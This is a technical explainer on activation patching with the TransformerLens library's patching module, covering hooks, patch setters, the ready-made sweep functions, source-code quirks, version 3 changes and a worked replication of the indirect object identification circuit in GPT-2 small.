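# The TransformerLens patching module: built-in functions for activation patching

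## Activation patching before the module

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding which internal parts of a language model matter for a particular answer. The experimenter runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms neural networks learn in training. Each patch tests one location, and even a small model has thousands, so researchers usually repeat the patch over every layer and word position and plot the results as a grid. `transformer_lens.patching`, a module in the open-source Python library TransformerLens, automates these sweeps, which experimenters would otherwise have to code by hand.

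### What there is to patch

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most language models since, that vector is the start of the residual stream: one running vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. In TransformerLens' names, where `resid_pre` is the residual stream at the start of a block and `resid_mid` the stream between its two layers:

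- `resid_mid` = `resid_pre` + `attn_out`
- `resid_pre` of the next block = `resid_mid` + `mlp_out`

All four are activations, the intermediate tensors that the model computes between its input tokens and its output. Any of them can be patched, but some are more specific than others. Patching `resid_pre` in block 7 replaces the sum of everything that the first seven blocks (0 to 6) have written at that position, while patching `attn_out` in block 7 replaces only the term that the block's attention layer adds to the sum.

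An attention layer breaks down further, into heads that work side by side and whose outputs add up. Each head computes a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v) at every position. The head compares the query at one position, the destination, with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, the sources. The result is the attention pattern, a grid of weights that sum to one for each destination. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, which gives the mixed value z, and an output matrix maps z back into the residual stream:

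- pattern[dest, src] = softmax over src of (q[dest] · k[src] / √d_head)
- z[dest] = Σ over src of pattern[dest, src] · v[src]

Activation patching can target separate parts of an attention head. Patching z replaces the head's whole contribution. Patching v changes the information the head moves but leaves its attention pattern fixed, while patching the pattern changes only which positions the head attends to. Patching q or k affects the head's output through the pattern, by changing the queries or the keys used to compute it.

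The shapes of these tensors matter because a patch is an assignment to a slice of an array. The axis orders below follow the comments in the module's source code, as reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025). The sizes are for one 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, 12 heads per block, residual vectors of length 768 and head vectors of length 64.

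| Activation | Axes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `resid_pre`, `resid_mid`, `attn_out`, `mlp_out` | batch, position, d_model | 1 × 15 × 768 |
| `q`, `k`, `v`, `z` | batch, position, head, d_head | 1 × 15 × 12 × 64 |
| `pattern` | batch, head, destination, source | 1 × 12 × 15 × 15 |

The batch axis indexes the prompts that go through the model together. The head axis comes before the position axes in the attention pattern and after the position axis in the other head activations.

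### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The documentation for TransformerLens's patching module, *transformer_lens.patching*, uses a pair of prompts about landmarks. The model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose we want to find where the model keeps the information that the first prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

The experimenter first runs the model on the clean prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and caches every activation. The corrupted run, on the Colosseum prompt, needs no cache. It only provides a baseline, such as the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". This difference should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the Colosseum tokens again but replaces one chosen activation with its value from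 the clean cache. Everything the model computed before that point still comes from the Colosseum prompt, and everything after it uses the patched value. If the logit difference is now higher than in the corrupted run, the patched activation carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. The LessWrong essay *how to think about activation patching* treats the extreme case, in which patching one head flips the answer from Rome to Paris, as strong evidence that the head held the key information about the Eiffel Tower.

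It is common to put the result on a scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference of that run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean answer completely. Negative scores and scores above 1 are both possible.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. To answer "Paris", the model has to detect that the prompt requires a fact, detect that the fact is a location, and retrieve the right location. The first two steps are the same for the Colosseum prompt, so the parts of the model that carry them out will have much the same activations in both runs, and patching them changes little. The experiment therefore identifies the parts that process the landmark itself.

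Direct logit attribution, an older technique, doesn't need a second prompt. It splits the final residual stream into the contributions of each layer and head and measures how much each adds to the score of the right answer. This works well for parts that write directly to the output, but it misses an early head that only passes information to a later one. Patching can detect such a head because a patch can go anywhere in the model.

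The documentation also says that it "helps a lot" if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. A patch at position 4 copies the clean vector at position 4 into the corrupted run at position 4. If the clean prompt has an extra token before that point, the vector for "is" may replace the one for "in", and the code will return a nearly meaningless number without raising an error. A patch that covers all positions at once would crash instead, because the two tensors have different shapes. The answer is also read from the logits at the last token, which is at a different position in each prompt.

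Whether the landmark prompts line up depends on the model's tokenizer, since "Eiffel Tower" is two words and "Colosseum" is one. The library's `to_str_tokens` method shows how each prompt is split. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that works through patching from scratch, recommends choosing prompts carefully or padding the start of the shorter one with a newline or a filler word such as "The". It also mentions left padding, which lines up the ends of the prompts so that the final logits can be read at the same position, but two landmarks of different lengths would still sit at different positions.

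### Who came up with it

The module's documentation and the library's notebooks credit the ROME paper, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, with introducing activation patching. The paper called the technique causal tracing and used it to study factual recall. Meng and colleagues corrupted the original prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of its subject, rather than using a second prompt like the one about the Colosseum, and then restored clean activations. Noise is convenient because the two runs always have the same length. The choice between noise and a matched prompt has other consequences, which are discussed later with how to interpret results.

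*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024), co-written by TransformerLens's creator, Neel Nanda, cites a different paper for the technique, by Vig and colleagues from 2020. If the 2020 work does count as activation patching, as the citation implies, then it is too strong to say that the ROME paper "introduced" the technique, and it would be safer to credit ROME with causal tracing, the version that uses noise. The terminology isn't settled either. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add resample ablation.

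### TransformerLens and its hooks

Nanda had worked on the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company with an internal tool called Garcon for looking inside models. After leaving to do independent research, he found good free software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals and nothing comparable to Garcon. He writes in the project description on PyPI's *TransformerLens* page that he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". So he wrote his own library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens, with an interface that borrows heavily from Garcon. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 26 August 2022. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library, which can load more than 9,000 models, according to the project.

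Nanda's stated aim was to minimize the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. For patching, the library lets users read activations, change them, and identify them by name. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates all three.

`run_with_cache` runs the model on some tokens and returns the logits and a cache of activations, which the user can look up by name. A full cache can take too much memory for large models or long prompts, so the method also accepts a name filter that selects which activations to keep.

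`run_with_hooks` runs the model with hooks attached. A hook is a function that receives an activation when the model computes it and may return a replacement. TransformerLens is built on the deep learning framework PyTorch, whose own hooks act on the inputs and outputs of whole layers. TransformerLens adds a hook point around every activation, so a user can edit, for example, the queries of one attention layer without knowing how the layer's code is organised.

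`get_act_name` translates a short name and a layer number into the full name of a hook point. For `pattern` and layer 0, it returns `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`.

The notebook also includes a warning that hooks are global state. A hook becomes part of the model and stays there until something removes it. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks at the end of the run, but before release 1.1.0 of the library, an error partway through could leave one attached, and every later run would then apply the old patch without the user knowing. Since that release, `run_with_hooks` cleans up even after an error. Users can also call `reset_hooks` to clear all hooks.

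Both notebooks load their models with `HookedTransformer`, the library's original model class. Version 3 deprecates it in favour of `TransformerBridge`, though the code for caching a run looks much the same.

### The loop by hand

With these tools a patching sweep takes about a dozen lines. The sketch below is a shortened version of the loop in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, with simpler names and without the scaling step:

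```python
def patch_position(act, hook, p):
    act[:, p, :] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, p, :]
    return act

grid = torch.zeros(n_layers, n_tokens)
for layer in range(n_layers):
    name = get_act_name("resid_pre", layer)
    for p in range(n_tokens):
        patch = partial(patch_position, p=p)
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        grid[layer, p] = metric(logits)
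```

The function at the top is the hook. It receives the corrupted activation, finds the clean activation of the same name in the cache, and copies the clean vector at position `p` into the corrupted activation. TransformerLens passes a hook function only the activation and the hook point, so the loop has to set the position beforehand with Python's `partial`. For each combination of layer and position, the two nested loops run the whole model on the corrupted prompt with a different patch and record the metric. With 12 layers and 15 tokens, that takes 180 forward passes.

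None of this is hard, and it probably explains patching better than any diagram, but most of the code has to be repeated for each new activation. The notebook studies indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name, and sweeps `resid_pre`, `attn_out`, `mlp_out`, `z`, `v` and the attention pattern. That takes five double loops, three hook functions and 972 forward passes. Every loop creates an empty grid, fixes an index with `partial`, calls `run_with_hooks` on the same corrupted tokens, computes the same logit difference, scales it and stores it. Only the name of the activation, the axes that the loops run over and the slice that the hook copies change. The main demo notebook repeats the residual stream loop with different variable names.

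Copying code can also introduce errors that are easy to miss. The hook for `z` and `v` selects a head on the third axis, but in the attention pattern the third axis is the destination position. Someone who reused the hook for the pattern would overwrite one row in all twelve heads instead of the whole pattern in one head. With 12 heads and 15 tokens, every index is valid, so Python would raise no error and the heatmap would look plausible. The notebook avoids this by giving the pattern its own hook. The type annotation on that hook labels the last axis `d_head` when it is really the source position, most likely a leftover from the function above it, but the wrong label doesn't affect the result.

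The repetition probably also limits what people try. The notebook never patches queries or keys. It patches each head at all positions at once, because adding a third dimension would be "somewhat more annoying". A sweep over layer, position and head would need another nested loop, another hook function, and 2,160 forward passes for each kind of activation.

Nanda wrote the module that replaced the hand-written loops himself. The release notes for version 1.1.0, as copied on the software security company Safety's *Transformer-lens* page, list "Added Utilities for Activation Patching + A Demo of how to use them" under his GitHub account, as pull request 165, so the module and its demo notebook arrived together. According to piwheels' *transformer-lens* page, version 1.0.0 came out on 16 January 2023 and version 1.1.0 on 4 February, so the pull request was probably merged between those dates.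 Version 1.1.1 came out on the same day as 1.1.0, with minor fixes to the new patching code. The module's central function is `generic_activation_patch`, whose arguments include the activation's name, the axes and the slice, which used to change from loop to loop. The hand-written loops are still in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, under a note that refers anyone who wants to use patching in practice to the module's demo notebook.

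## How the module works

To run a sweep, the user supplies a model, the corrupted tokens, the cache from the clean run, and a patching metric, which is a function that turns the model's output logits into one number. A sweep over the residual stream then looks like this:

```python
import transformer_lens.patching as patching

_, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)
grid = patching.get_act_patch_resid_pre(model, corrupted_tokens, clean_cache, metric)
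```

`get_act_patch_resid_pre` returns a result with one row per layer and one column per token. It is one of 15 ready-made functions, all thin wrappers around `generic_activation_patch`. A coverage report that TransformerLens published in July 2025 includes the source code of this general function.

### The general function

`generic_activation_patch` needs three more arguments: the short name of an activation, a patch setter (the small function that copies the chosen slice of the clean activation into the corrupted one), and a list of the axes to sweep over, such as `("layer", "pos")`. With `resid_pre`, GPT-2 small and a 15-token prompt, it goes through these steps:

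1. It looks up the length of each axis. The numbers of layers and heads come from the model's configuration, and the number of positions comes from the corrupted tokens.
2. It builds a table with one row for every combination of indices, from (0, 0) to (11, 14), which makes 180 rows. The first column must be the layer.
3. It creates a 12 × 15 tensor of zeros for the results.
4. For each row, it combines the layer number with the short name to get the full name of the activation. Row (7, 4) gives `blocks.7.hook_resid_pre`.
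5. It fetches the clean activation with that name from the cache and binds it to a hook, along with the row's indices.
6. It runs the whole model on the corrupted tokens. When the model reaches block 7, the hook calls the patch setter, and the model carries on with the patched activation.
7. It applies the metric to the logits and stores the number at `[7, 4]` in the results.

The metric receives the logits for every prompt and every position, so it has to select the final token itself. It also has to return a one-element tensor, because the function calls `.item()` on the result and a Python float has no such method. The module doesn't scale the scores, so anyone who wants scaled scores has to write the formula into the metric.

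One forward pass can handle a batch of prompt pairs. The setter patches the same position in every prompt, so corresponding tokens must be at the same positions across all pairs. The metric usually averages over the pairs. The clean cache should hold the same number of prompts as the corrupted batch. If it holds only one, PyTorch will copy that prompt's activation into every corrupted prompt without raising an error.

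Each pass starts from the first layer. A patch in block 7 can't affect blocks 0 to 6, but the function still recomputes them for every row.

### The patch setters

The module has six patch setters. They differ in the slice they copy:

| Patch setter | Indices | Slice |
|---|---|---|
| `layer_pos_patch_setter` | layer, position | `[:, pos, ...]` |
| `layer_pos_head_vector_patch_setter` | layer, position, head | `[:, pos, head]` |
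| `layer_head_vector_patch_setter` | layer, head | `[:, :, head]` |
| `layer_head_pattern_patch_setter` | layer, head | `[:, head, :, :]` |
| `layer_head_pos_pattern_patch_setter` | layer, head, destination | `[:, head, dest, :]` |
| `layer_head_dest_src_pos_pattern_patch_setter` | layer, head, destination, source | `[:, head, dest, src]` |

The setters without `pattern` in their names assume the position axis comes right after the batch axis. The `pattern` setters assume the axes are in the order batch, head, destination, source. No setter uses the layer number, because the general function has already used it to pick the activation.

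Each setter checks that it receives the right number of indices, but not what the activation's axes represent. For example, `layer_head_vector_patch_setter` will accept an attention pattern and overwrite one row in every head, the same silent mistake that the hand-written loops allowed. The ready-made functions avoid this mistake because each one specifies both the activation and the setter.

The attention weights for each destination sum to one, but patching a single entry of the pattern with its clean value generally changes that sum, so the head adds slightly too much or too little in total. Patching the attention scores before the softmax avoids this because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, but it also changes the other weights in the row.

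### The ready-made functions

Python's `functools.partial` takes a function, fills in some of its arguments and returns a new function that needs only the rest. The module creates all 15 ready-made functions in this way:

```python
get_act_patch_resid_pre = partial(
    generic_activation_patch,
    patch_setter=layer_pos_patch_setter,
    activation_name="resid_pre",
    index_axis_names=("layer", "pos"),
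)
```

The table lists these functions and three helpers that run several of them in turn. Every name starts with `get_act_patch_`, which the table leaves out. The sizes are again for GPT-2 small and a 15-token prompt.

| Function | Activation | Output axes | Output shape | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `resid_pre` | `resid_pre` | layer, position | 12 × 15 | 180 |
| `resid_mid` | `resid_mid` | layer, position | 12 × 15 | 180 |
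| `attn_out` | `attn_out` | layer, position | 12 × 15 | 180 |
| `mlp_out` | `mlp_out` | layer, position | 12 × 15 | 180 |
| `attn_head_out_all_pos` | `z` | layer, head | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| `attn_head_q_all_pos` | `q` | layer, head | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| `attn_head_k_all_pos` | `k` | layer, head | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| `attn_head_v_all_pos` | `v` | layer, head | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| `attn_head_pattern_all_pos` | `pattern` | layer, head | 12 × 12 | 144 |
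| `attn_head_out_by_pos` | `z` | layer, position, head | 12 × 15 × 12 | 2,160 |
| `attn_head_q_by_pos` | `q` | layer, position, head | 12 × 15 × 12 | 2,160 |
| `attn_head_k_by_pos` | `k` | layer, position, head | 12 × 15 × 12 | 2,160 |
| `attn_head_v_by_pos` | `v` | layer, position, head | 12 × 15 × 12 | 2,160 |
| `attn_head_pattern_by_pos` | `pattern` | layer, head, destination | 12 × 12 × 15 | 2,160 |
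| `attn_head_pattern_dest_src_pos` | `pattern` | layer, head, destination, source | 12 × 12 × 15 × 15 | 32,400 |
| `block_every` | `resid_pre`, `attn_out`, `mlp_out` | activation, layer, position | 3 × 12 × 15 | 540 |
| `attn_head_all_pos_every` | `z`, `q`, `k`, `v`, `pattern` | activation, layer, head | 5 × 12 × 12 | 720 |
| `attn_head_by_pos_every` | `z`, `q`, `k`, `v`, `pattern` | activation, layer, position, head | 5 × 12 × 15 × 12 | 10,800 |

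The `all_pos` functions patch a head at every position at once, so here they need a fifteenth as many forward passes as the `by_pos` versions. It usually makes sense to run them first and look at individual positions only for the heads that turn out to matter.

A head's queries, pattern rows and outputs are indexed by destination position, and its keys and values by source position. `attn_head_by_pos_every` stacks all five results into one tensor with a single position axis, so if a head moves information from token 4 to token 14, its output will probably show a clear effect at position 14 and its values at position 4.

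Nearly half of the 32,400 passes in the sweep over single pattern entries are wasted. A token can't attend to later tokens, so 105 of the 225 entries in each 15 × 15 pattern are zero in both runs, and the 15,120 passes that patch them have no effect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster approximation for sweeps of this size that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### A custom sweep

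The six axis names that the general function accepts cover layers, positions and heads, but not neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Suppose that an `mlp_out` sweep shows a strong effect at the final position in block 9, and the user wants to know which neurons carry it. That takes a new patch setter and a table of indices, passed as `index_df`:

```python
def final_neuron_setter(corrupted, index, clean):
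    layer, neuron = index
    corrupted[:, -1, neuron] = clean[:, -1, neuron]
    return corrupted

rows = pd.DataFrame(
    [(9, n) for n in range(model.cfg.d_mlp)],
    columns=["layer", "neuron"],
)

with torch.no_grad():
    effects = patching.generic_activation_patch(
        model, corrupted_tokens, clean_cache, metric,
        patch_setter=final_neuron_setter,
        activation_name="pre",
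        index_df=rows,
    )
```

`pre` is each neuron's value before the MLP's nonlinearity. In GPT-2, a neuron's output depends only on its own `pre` value, so patching `pre` has the same effect as patching the output. Sweeping one layer takes 3,072 forward passes, compared with 36,864 for all layers combined, so it helps to pick the layer first.

With `index_df`, the result is a flat tensor with one score per row of the table, in the same order. `effects.topk(10)` therefore returns the ten largest scores and their row numbers, which here are also the neuron numbers.

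The table should contain only whole numbers. If one column holds decimals, pandas converts the whole row to decimals as the function reads it. Layer 9 then becomes 9.0, and the lookup fails because no activation has a name with 9.0 in it.

A custom table can also shorten a standard sweep. For the attention pattern, the module's `make_df_from_ranges` builds a full table of 32,400 rows, and dropping the rows where the source comes after the destination leaves 17,280.

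### Quirks in the source code

A user can shorten a standard sweep by passing `index_df` to a ready-made function along with `index_axis_names=None`. The TransformerLens API page lists `index_df` among these functions' arguments, but passing it alone raises an `AssertionError` with no message, because each function already sets `index_axis_names` and the general function accepts only one of the two. Adding `index_axis_names=None` works because a caller can override any keyword argument that `partial` has filled in. Passing `activation_name="attn_scores"` to the pattern functions likewise makes them sweep over attention scores.

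The documentation also wrongly describes a patch setter's third argument as the whole clean cache. The setter receives one tensor, the clean version of the activation it is about to patch, so a setter that looks up an activation by name in that argument will crash. A setter that uses a second activation can still refer to the `clean_cache` variable in the surrounding code. The documentation also mentions an `index_to_act_name` function, which doesn't exist in the module and is probably left over from an earlier design.

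The module doesn't turn off automatic differentiation, in which PyTorch records operations in case the user later wants gradients. A sweep doesn't need gradients because it reduces every result to a plain number. The `torch.no_grad()` in the example above saves memory on every pass without changing the results.

The three helpers call their last argument `metric`, while the other functions call it `patching_metric`. Passing it by position works for both.

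A more serious problem affects the many newer models that use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The patching module takes the length of the head axis from `cfg.n_heads`, the number of query heads. But a check in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that stored keys in these models have only `n_key_value_heads` heads. In a model with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, a sweep over `k` or `v` should patch heads 0 to 7 of the first layer and then fail with an index error at head 8.

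`attn_head_all_pos_every` would hit the same error later, after finishing the sweeps over outputs and queries. If the model also had 32 layers, the helper would run 2,056 forward passes and return nothing, because it only returns results at the end. A custom table that lists the 8 key-value heads avoids the error. Each patch then changes the keys or values for four query heads at once, so the results don't show which of the four is responsible for an effect.

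The library's automatic tests didn't catch these problems, probably because they never ran a patch. According to the coverage report, the tests ran 47% of the module's 140 statements. Loading the file and building one table of indices would be enough to reach about that figure, because most of the remaining statements are inside the patching functions. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 47%* (2024), from eight months earlier, gives the same two numbers, which suggests that the code hardly changed in between.

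### TransformerLens 3

The rest of the library has changed much more than the module itself. Larson (2026) announced TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026. Its main addition is `TransformerBridge`, which replaces `HookedTransformer`.

`HookedTransformer` is the library's own implementation of a transformer, and the maintainers had to fit every new kind of model into it by hand. `TransformerBridge` keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose software most open models run on, and attaches hook points to it. For patching, the change looks small:

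```python
# Version 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The module requires a model to provide only `run_with_hooks`, a few configuration values, and a cache that can be searched by name. The TransformerLens migration guide lists `run_with_hooks`, `run_with_cache` and the configuration as unchanged. The bridge renames the hook points but accepts the old names as aliases, so `blocks.7.hook_resid_pre` still refers to what is now `blocks.7.hook_in`. The module's type hints specify a `HookedTransformer`, but Python does not enforce type hints at runtime.

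`HookedTransformer` adjusted a model's weights on loading. LayerNorm centres and rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, and `HookedTransformer` merged LayerNorm's weights into the layer that follows. It also subtracted averages from several other weight matrices. The bridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`.

For most sweeps on GPT-2, this shouldn't affect the results. The adjusted model's logits differ from the original's only by a shift that is equal for every token in the vocabulary, so predictions and logit differences stay the same. A metric based on one raw logit will give different numbers. Patching single attention pattern entries will too, because the processing moves each head's value bias into the output bias, which preserves the model's output only while the attention weights sum to one.

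The clean cache and the patched runs must use the same weights, whichever the user chooses. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the call to enable compatibility mode changes the weights permanently and should be made only once. The safe order is to load the model, enable compatibility mode, and then cache the clean run.

The library's documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names work without calling `enable_compatibility_mode`. According to the migration guide, they do, but according to the compatibility page, they are registered only after the call. The bridge's source code from June 2026 supports the migration guide, since it registers the aliases as soon as it creates the model. In either case, calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` makes the old names available and keeps the original weights.

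The same setup step reshapes `z` from one long vector per position into separate heads. If `z` were left as a vector of 768 numbers, the setter for head 5 would copy only the sixth number instead of the head's whole output. The sweep would still run without errors, but nearly every head would look unimportant.

There is some doubt about `resid_mid` as well. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as aliases for the same hook point, although `resid_mid` should be the sum of `resid_pre` and `attn_out`. This may just be an error in the page. If it isn't, `get_act_patch_resid_mid` would return the results for `attn_out` under the wrong name. Two quick checks on the clean cache cover both problems:

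```python
def act(name):
    return clean_cache[get_act_name(name, 0)]

print(act("z").shape)  # GPT-2 small, 15 tokens: 1, 15, 12, 64
print(torch.allclose(act("resid_mid"), act("resid_pre") + act("attn_out"), atol=1e-4))  # True
```

These checks take a minute and are worth doing because the version 3 documentation describes tests of the bridge's hooks and numerical output, but no tests of the patching functions. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* still points to `patching.py` for systematic sweeps, so the maintainers evidently expect people to use it.

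The bridge also lets users apply the module to models it wasn't written for. Some hybrid models have attention in only some of their layers, but the ready-made functions sweep over every layer and would fail at the first one without attention. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documents a method, `blocks_with("attn")`, that finds the layers with attention for use in a custom table. The page also shows that by June, users could again split a model across several GPUs with `n_devices`, an option missing from the first release of version 3.

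Existing code can keep using `HookedTransformer` for now. Larson plans to keep the class working throughout version 3 and remove it in the next major version. The aliases for the old hook names may be removed at the same time. The patching module would then need an update, because it finds every activation by its old name.

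## Repeating the indirect object identification study

The usual way to learn patching in TransformerLens is to repeat a study whose results are already public. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small finishes sentences about two people. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the missing name should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They describe the roles of individual attention heads, so anyone who repeats the study with patching sweeps can check which heads the sweeps find or miss.

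The task is indirect object identification (IOI). In each prompt, the first clause introduces two people and the second repeats the subject. Below, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, and IO is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of these sentences, which they built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since the sentence can also continue with words like "the" or "them". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task, presumably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

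### The published circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out one task. The IOI circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Together the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does | Heads |
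|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | token after S1 | copies information about S1 onto the next token | two heads |
| Duplicate token | S2 | attends to S1 and records its position | include L3H0 |
| Induction | S2 | attends to the token after S1, with the same result | include L5H5, L6H9 |
| S-inhibition | final token | attends to S2 and steers the name movers away from the subject | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
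| Name mover | final token | attends to IO and copies it to the output | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 |
| Negative name mover | final token | attends to names and lowers their scores | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Backup name mover | final token | copies the name if the name movers are out of action | eight, including L10H10 |

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" at S1 and more to "Mary". Nobody knows for certain why the model also has heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

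The team found most of this with path patching, a more selective variant of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen later components, so it shows which components the head affects directly. The team started at the logits and worked backwards, first to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, which affect the name movers' queries, and then to the heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values. The module's functions replace an activation for everything downstream of it, so they can show that a head matters but not which later components it affects directly.

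The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small rules out whichever name occurs twice, then repeating the indirect object too should cause errors. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. On sentences like this, the model ranked the subject above the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the increase.

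### Prompts and metric

TransformerLens' *Tutorials* lists the module's notebook, "Activation Patching in TransformerLens", as a companion to the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. The results below come from the demo's hand-written loops. The module patches the same slices of the same activations, so with the same model, prompts and metric it computes the same quantities.

TransformerLens's notebook uses four sentences, each in two versions that differ only at S2. Every name is a single token, and every prompt has 15 tokens, including the marker that starts the text. S2 is at position 10 and the final "to" is at position 14. These are the clean logit differences:

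| Sentence | First name is the answer | Second name is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the shops, … gave the bag to | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| When Tom and James went to the park, … gave the ball to | 2.71 | 3.80 |
| When Dan and Sid went to the shops, … gave an apple to | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| After Martin and Amy went to the park, … gave a drink to | 2.60 | 5.77 |

The average is 3.55, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. In all four pairs the model does better when the answer is the second name, and for Dan and Sid the gap is large. The model may be biased towards the later name or towards these particular names. The prompts don't show which, because the order of the names in the first clause never changes. Either bias helps one prompt of the pair as much as it hurts the other, so most of it cancels in the average.

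For the corrupted run, each prompt swaps places with its partner while the answers stay where they are. The batch therefore contains the same eight prompts in a different order, and the average logit difference is exactly reversed, at −3.55. With a model loaded as in the previous section, the set-up is:

```python
pairs = [
    ("When John and Mary went to the shops,{} gave the bag to", " John", " Mary"),
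    ("When Tom and James went to the park,{} gave the ball to", " Tom", " James"),
    ("When Dan and Sid went to the shops,{} gave an apple to", " Dan", " Sid"),
    ("After Martin and Amy went to the park,{} gave a drink to", " Martin", " Amy"),
]
prompts, answers = [], []
for text, first, second in pairs:
    prompts += [text.format(first), text.format(second)]
    answers += [(second, first), (first, second)]  # (right, wrong)

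clean_tokens = model.to_tokens(prompts, prepend_bos=True)
corrupted_tokens = clean_tokens[[1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6]]
answer_tokens = torch.tensor(
    [[model.to_single_token(name) for name in pair] for pair in answers],
    device=clean_tokens.device,
)

def logit_diff(logits):
    right, wrong = logits[:, -1].gather(-1, answer_tokens).unbind(-1)
    return (right - wrong).mean()

with torch.no_grad():
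    clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)
    clean = logit_diff(clean_logits)                 # 3.55
    corrupted = logit_diff(model(corrupted_tokens))  # -3.55

def metric(logits):
    return (logit_diff(logits) - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

The metric is the normalised logit difference, on the same scale as before, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. If a patch raises the logit difference from −3.55 to 1.42, the score is (1.42 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 0.70.

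A score of 0.5 means the logit difference is zero, so the model has no preference between the names. Nanda points out that a patch could reach this score just by removing the model's preference for the wrong name, without adding any information about the right one. At a score of 0.70, the model favours the right name by about 4 to 1.

The notebook's six sweeps then take one line each:

```python
args = (model, corrupted_tokens, clean_cache, metric)
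with torch.no_grad():
    resid = patching.get_act_patch_resid_pre(*args)
    attn = patching.get_act_patch_attn_out(*args)
    mlp = patching.get_act_patch_mlp_out(*args)
    heads = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(*args)
    values = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_v_all_pos(*args)
    patterns = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_pattern_all_pos(*args)
```

### From the second subject to the final token

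Some scores in the residual stream grid can be predicted from the prompts. Paired prompts are identical up to S2, and a token can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at positions 0 to 9 are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. At the start of layer 0, the runs differ only at S2, so patching it must score 1. After the last layer, the model's answer depends only on the final token's activations, so patching them there would also score 1.

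The experiment also shows that the effect stays at S2 through the early layers, then moves to the final token at layers 7 and 8 without passing through "gave", "the" or "bag". A single patch at the right position for the layer restores almost all of the clean performance.

This is evidence about where the information is, not what the model does with it. Nanda gives an alternative explanation that fits the same grid, in which heads in layers 7 and 8 could copy the subject's name to the final token and the model could then output every earlier name except that one. The model would then handle the duplication at the final token rather than at S2.

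The `attn_out` and `mlp_out` sweeps patch the output of each attention or MLP layer separately, rather than the whole residual stream. Early attention layers matter at S2, and later ones matter at the final token. Layers 7 and 8 have a significant effect, layer 9 has a positive one, and layers 10 and 11 don't help. Direct logit attribution, which the notebook runs before any patching, also shows that layer 9 is helpful and layers 10 and 11 are harmful. It doesn't show the importance of layers 7 and 8, because they affect the answer through later heads.

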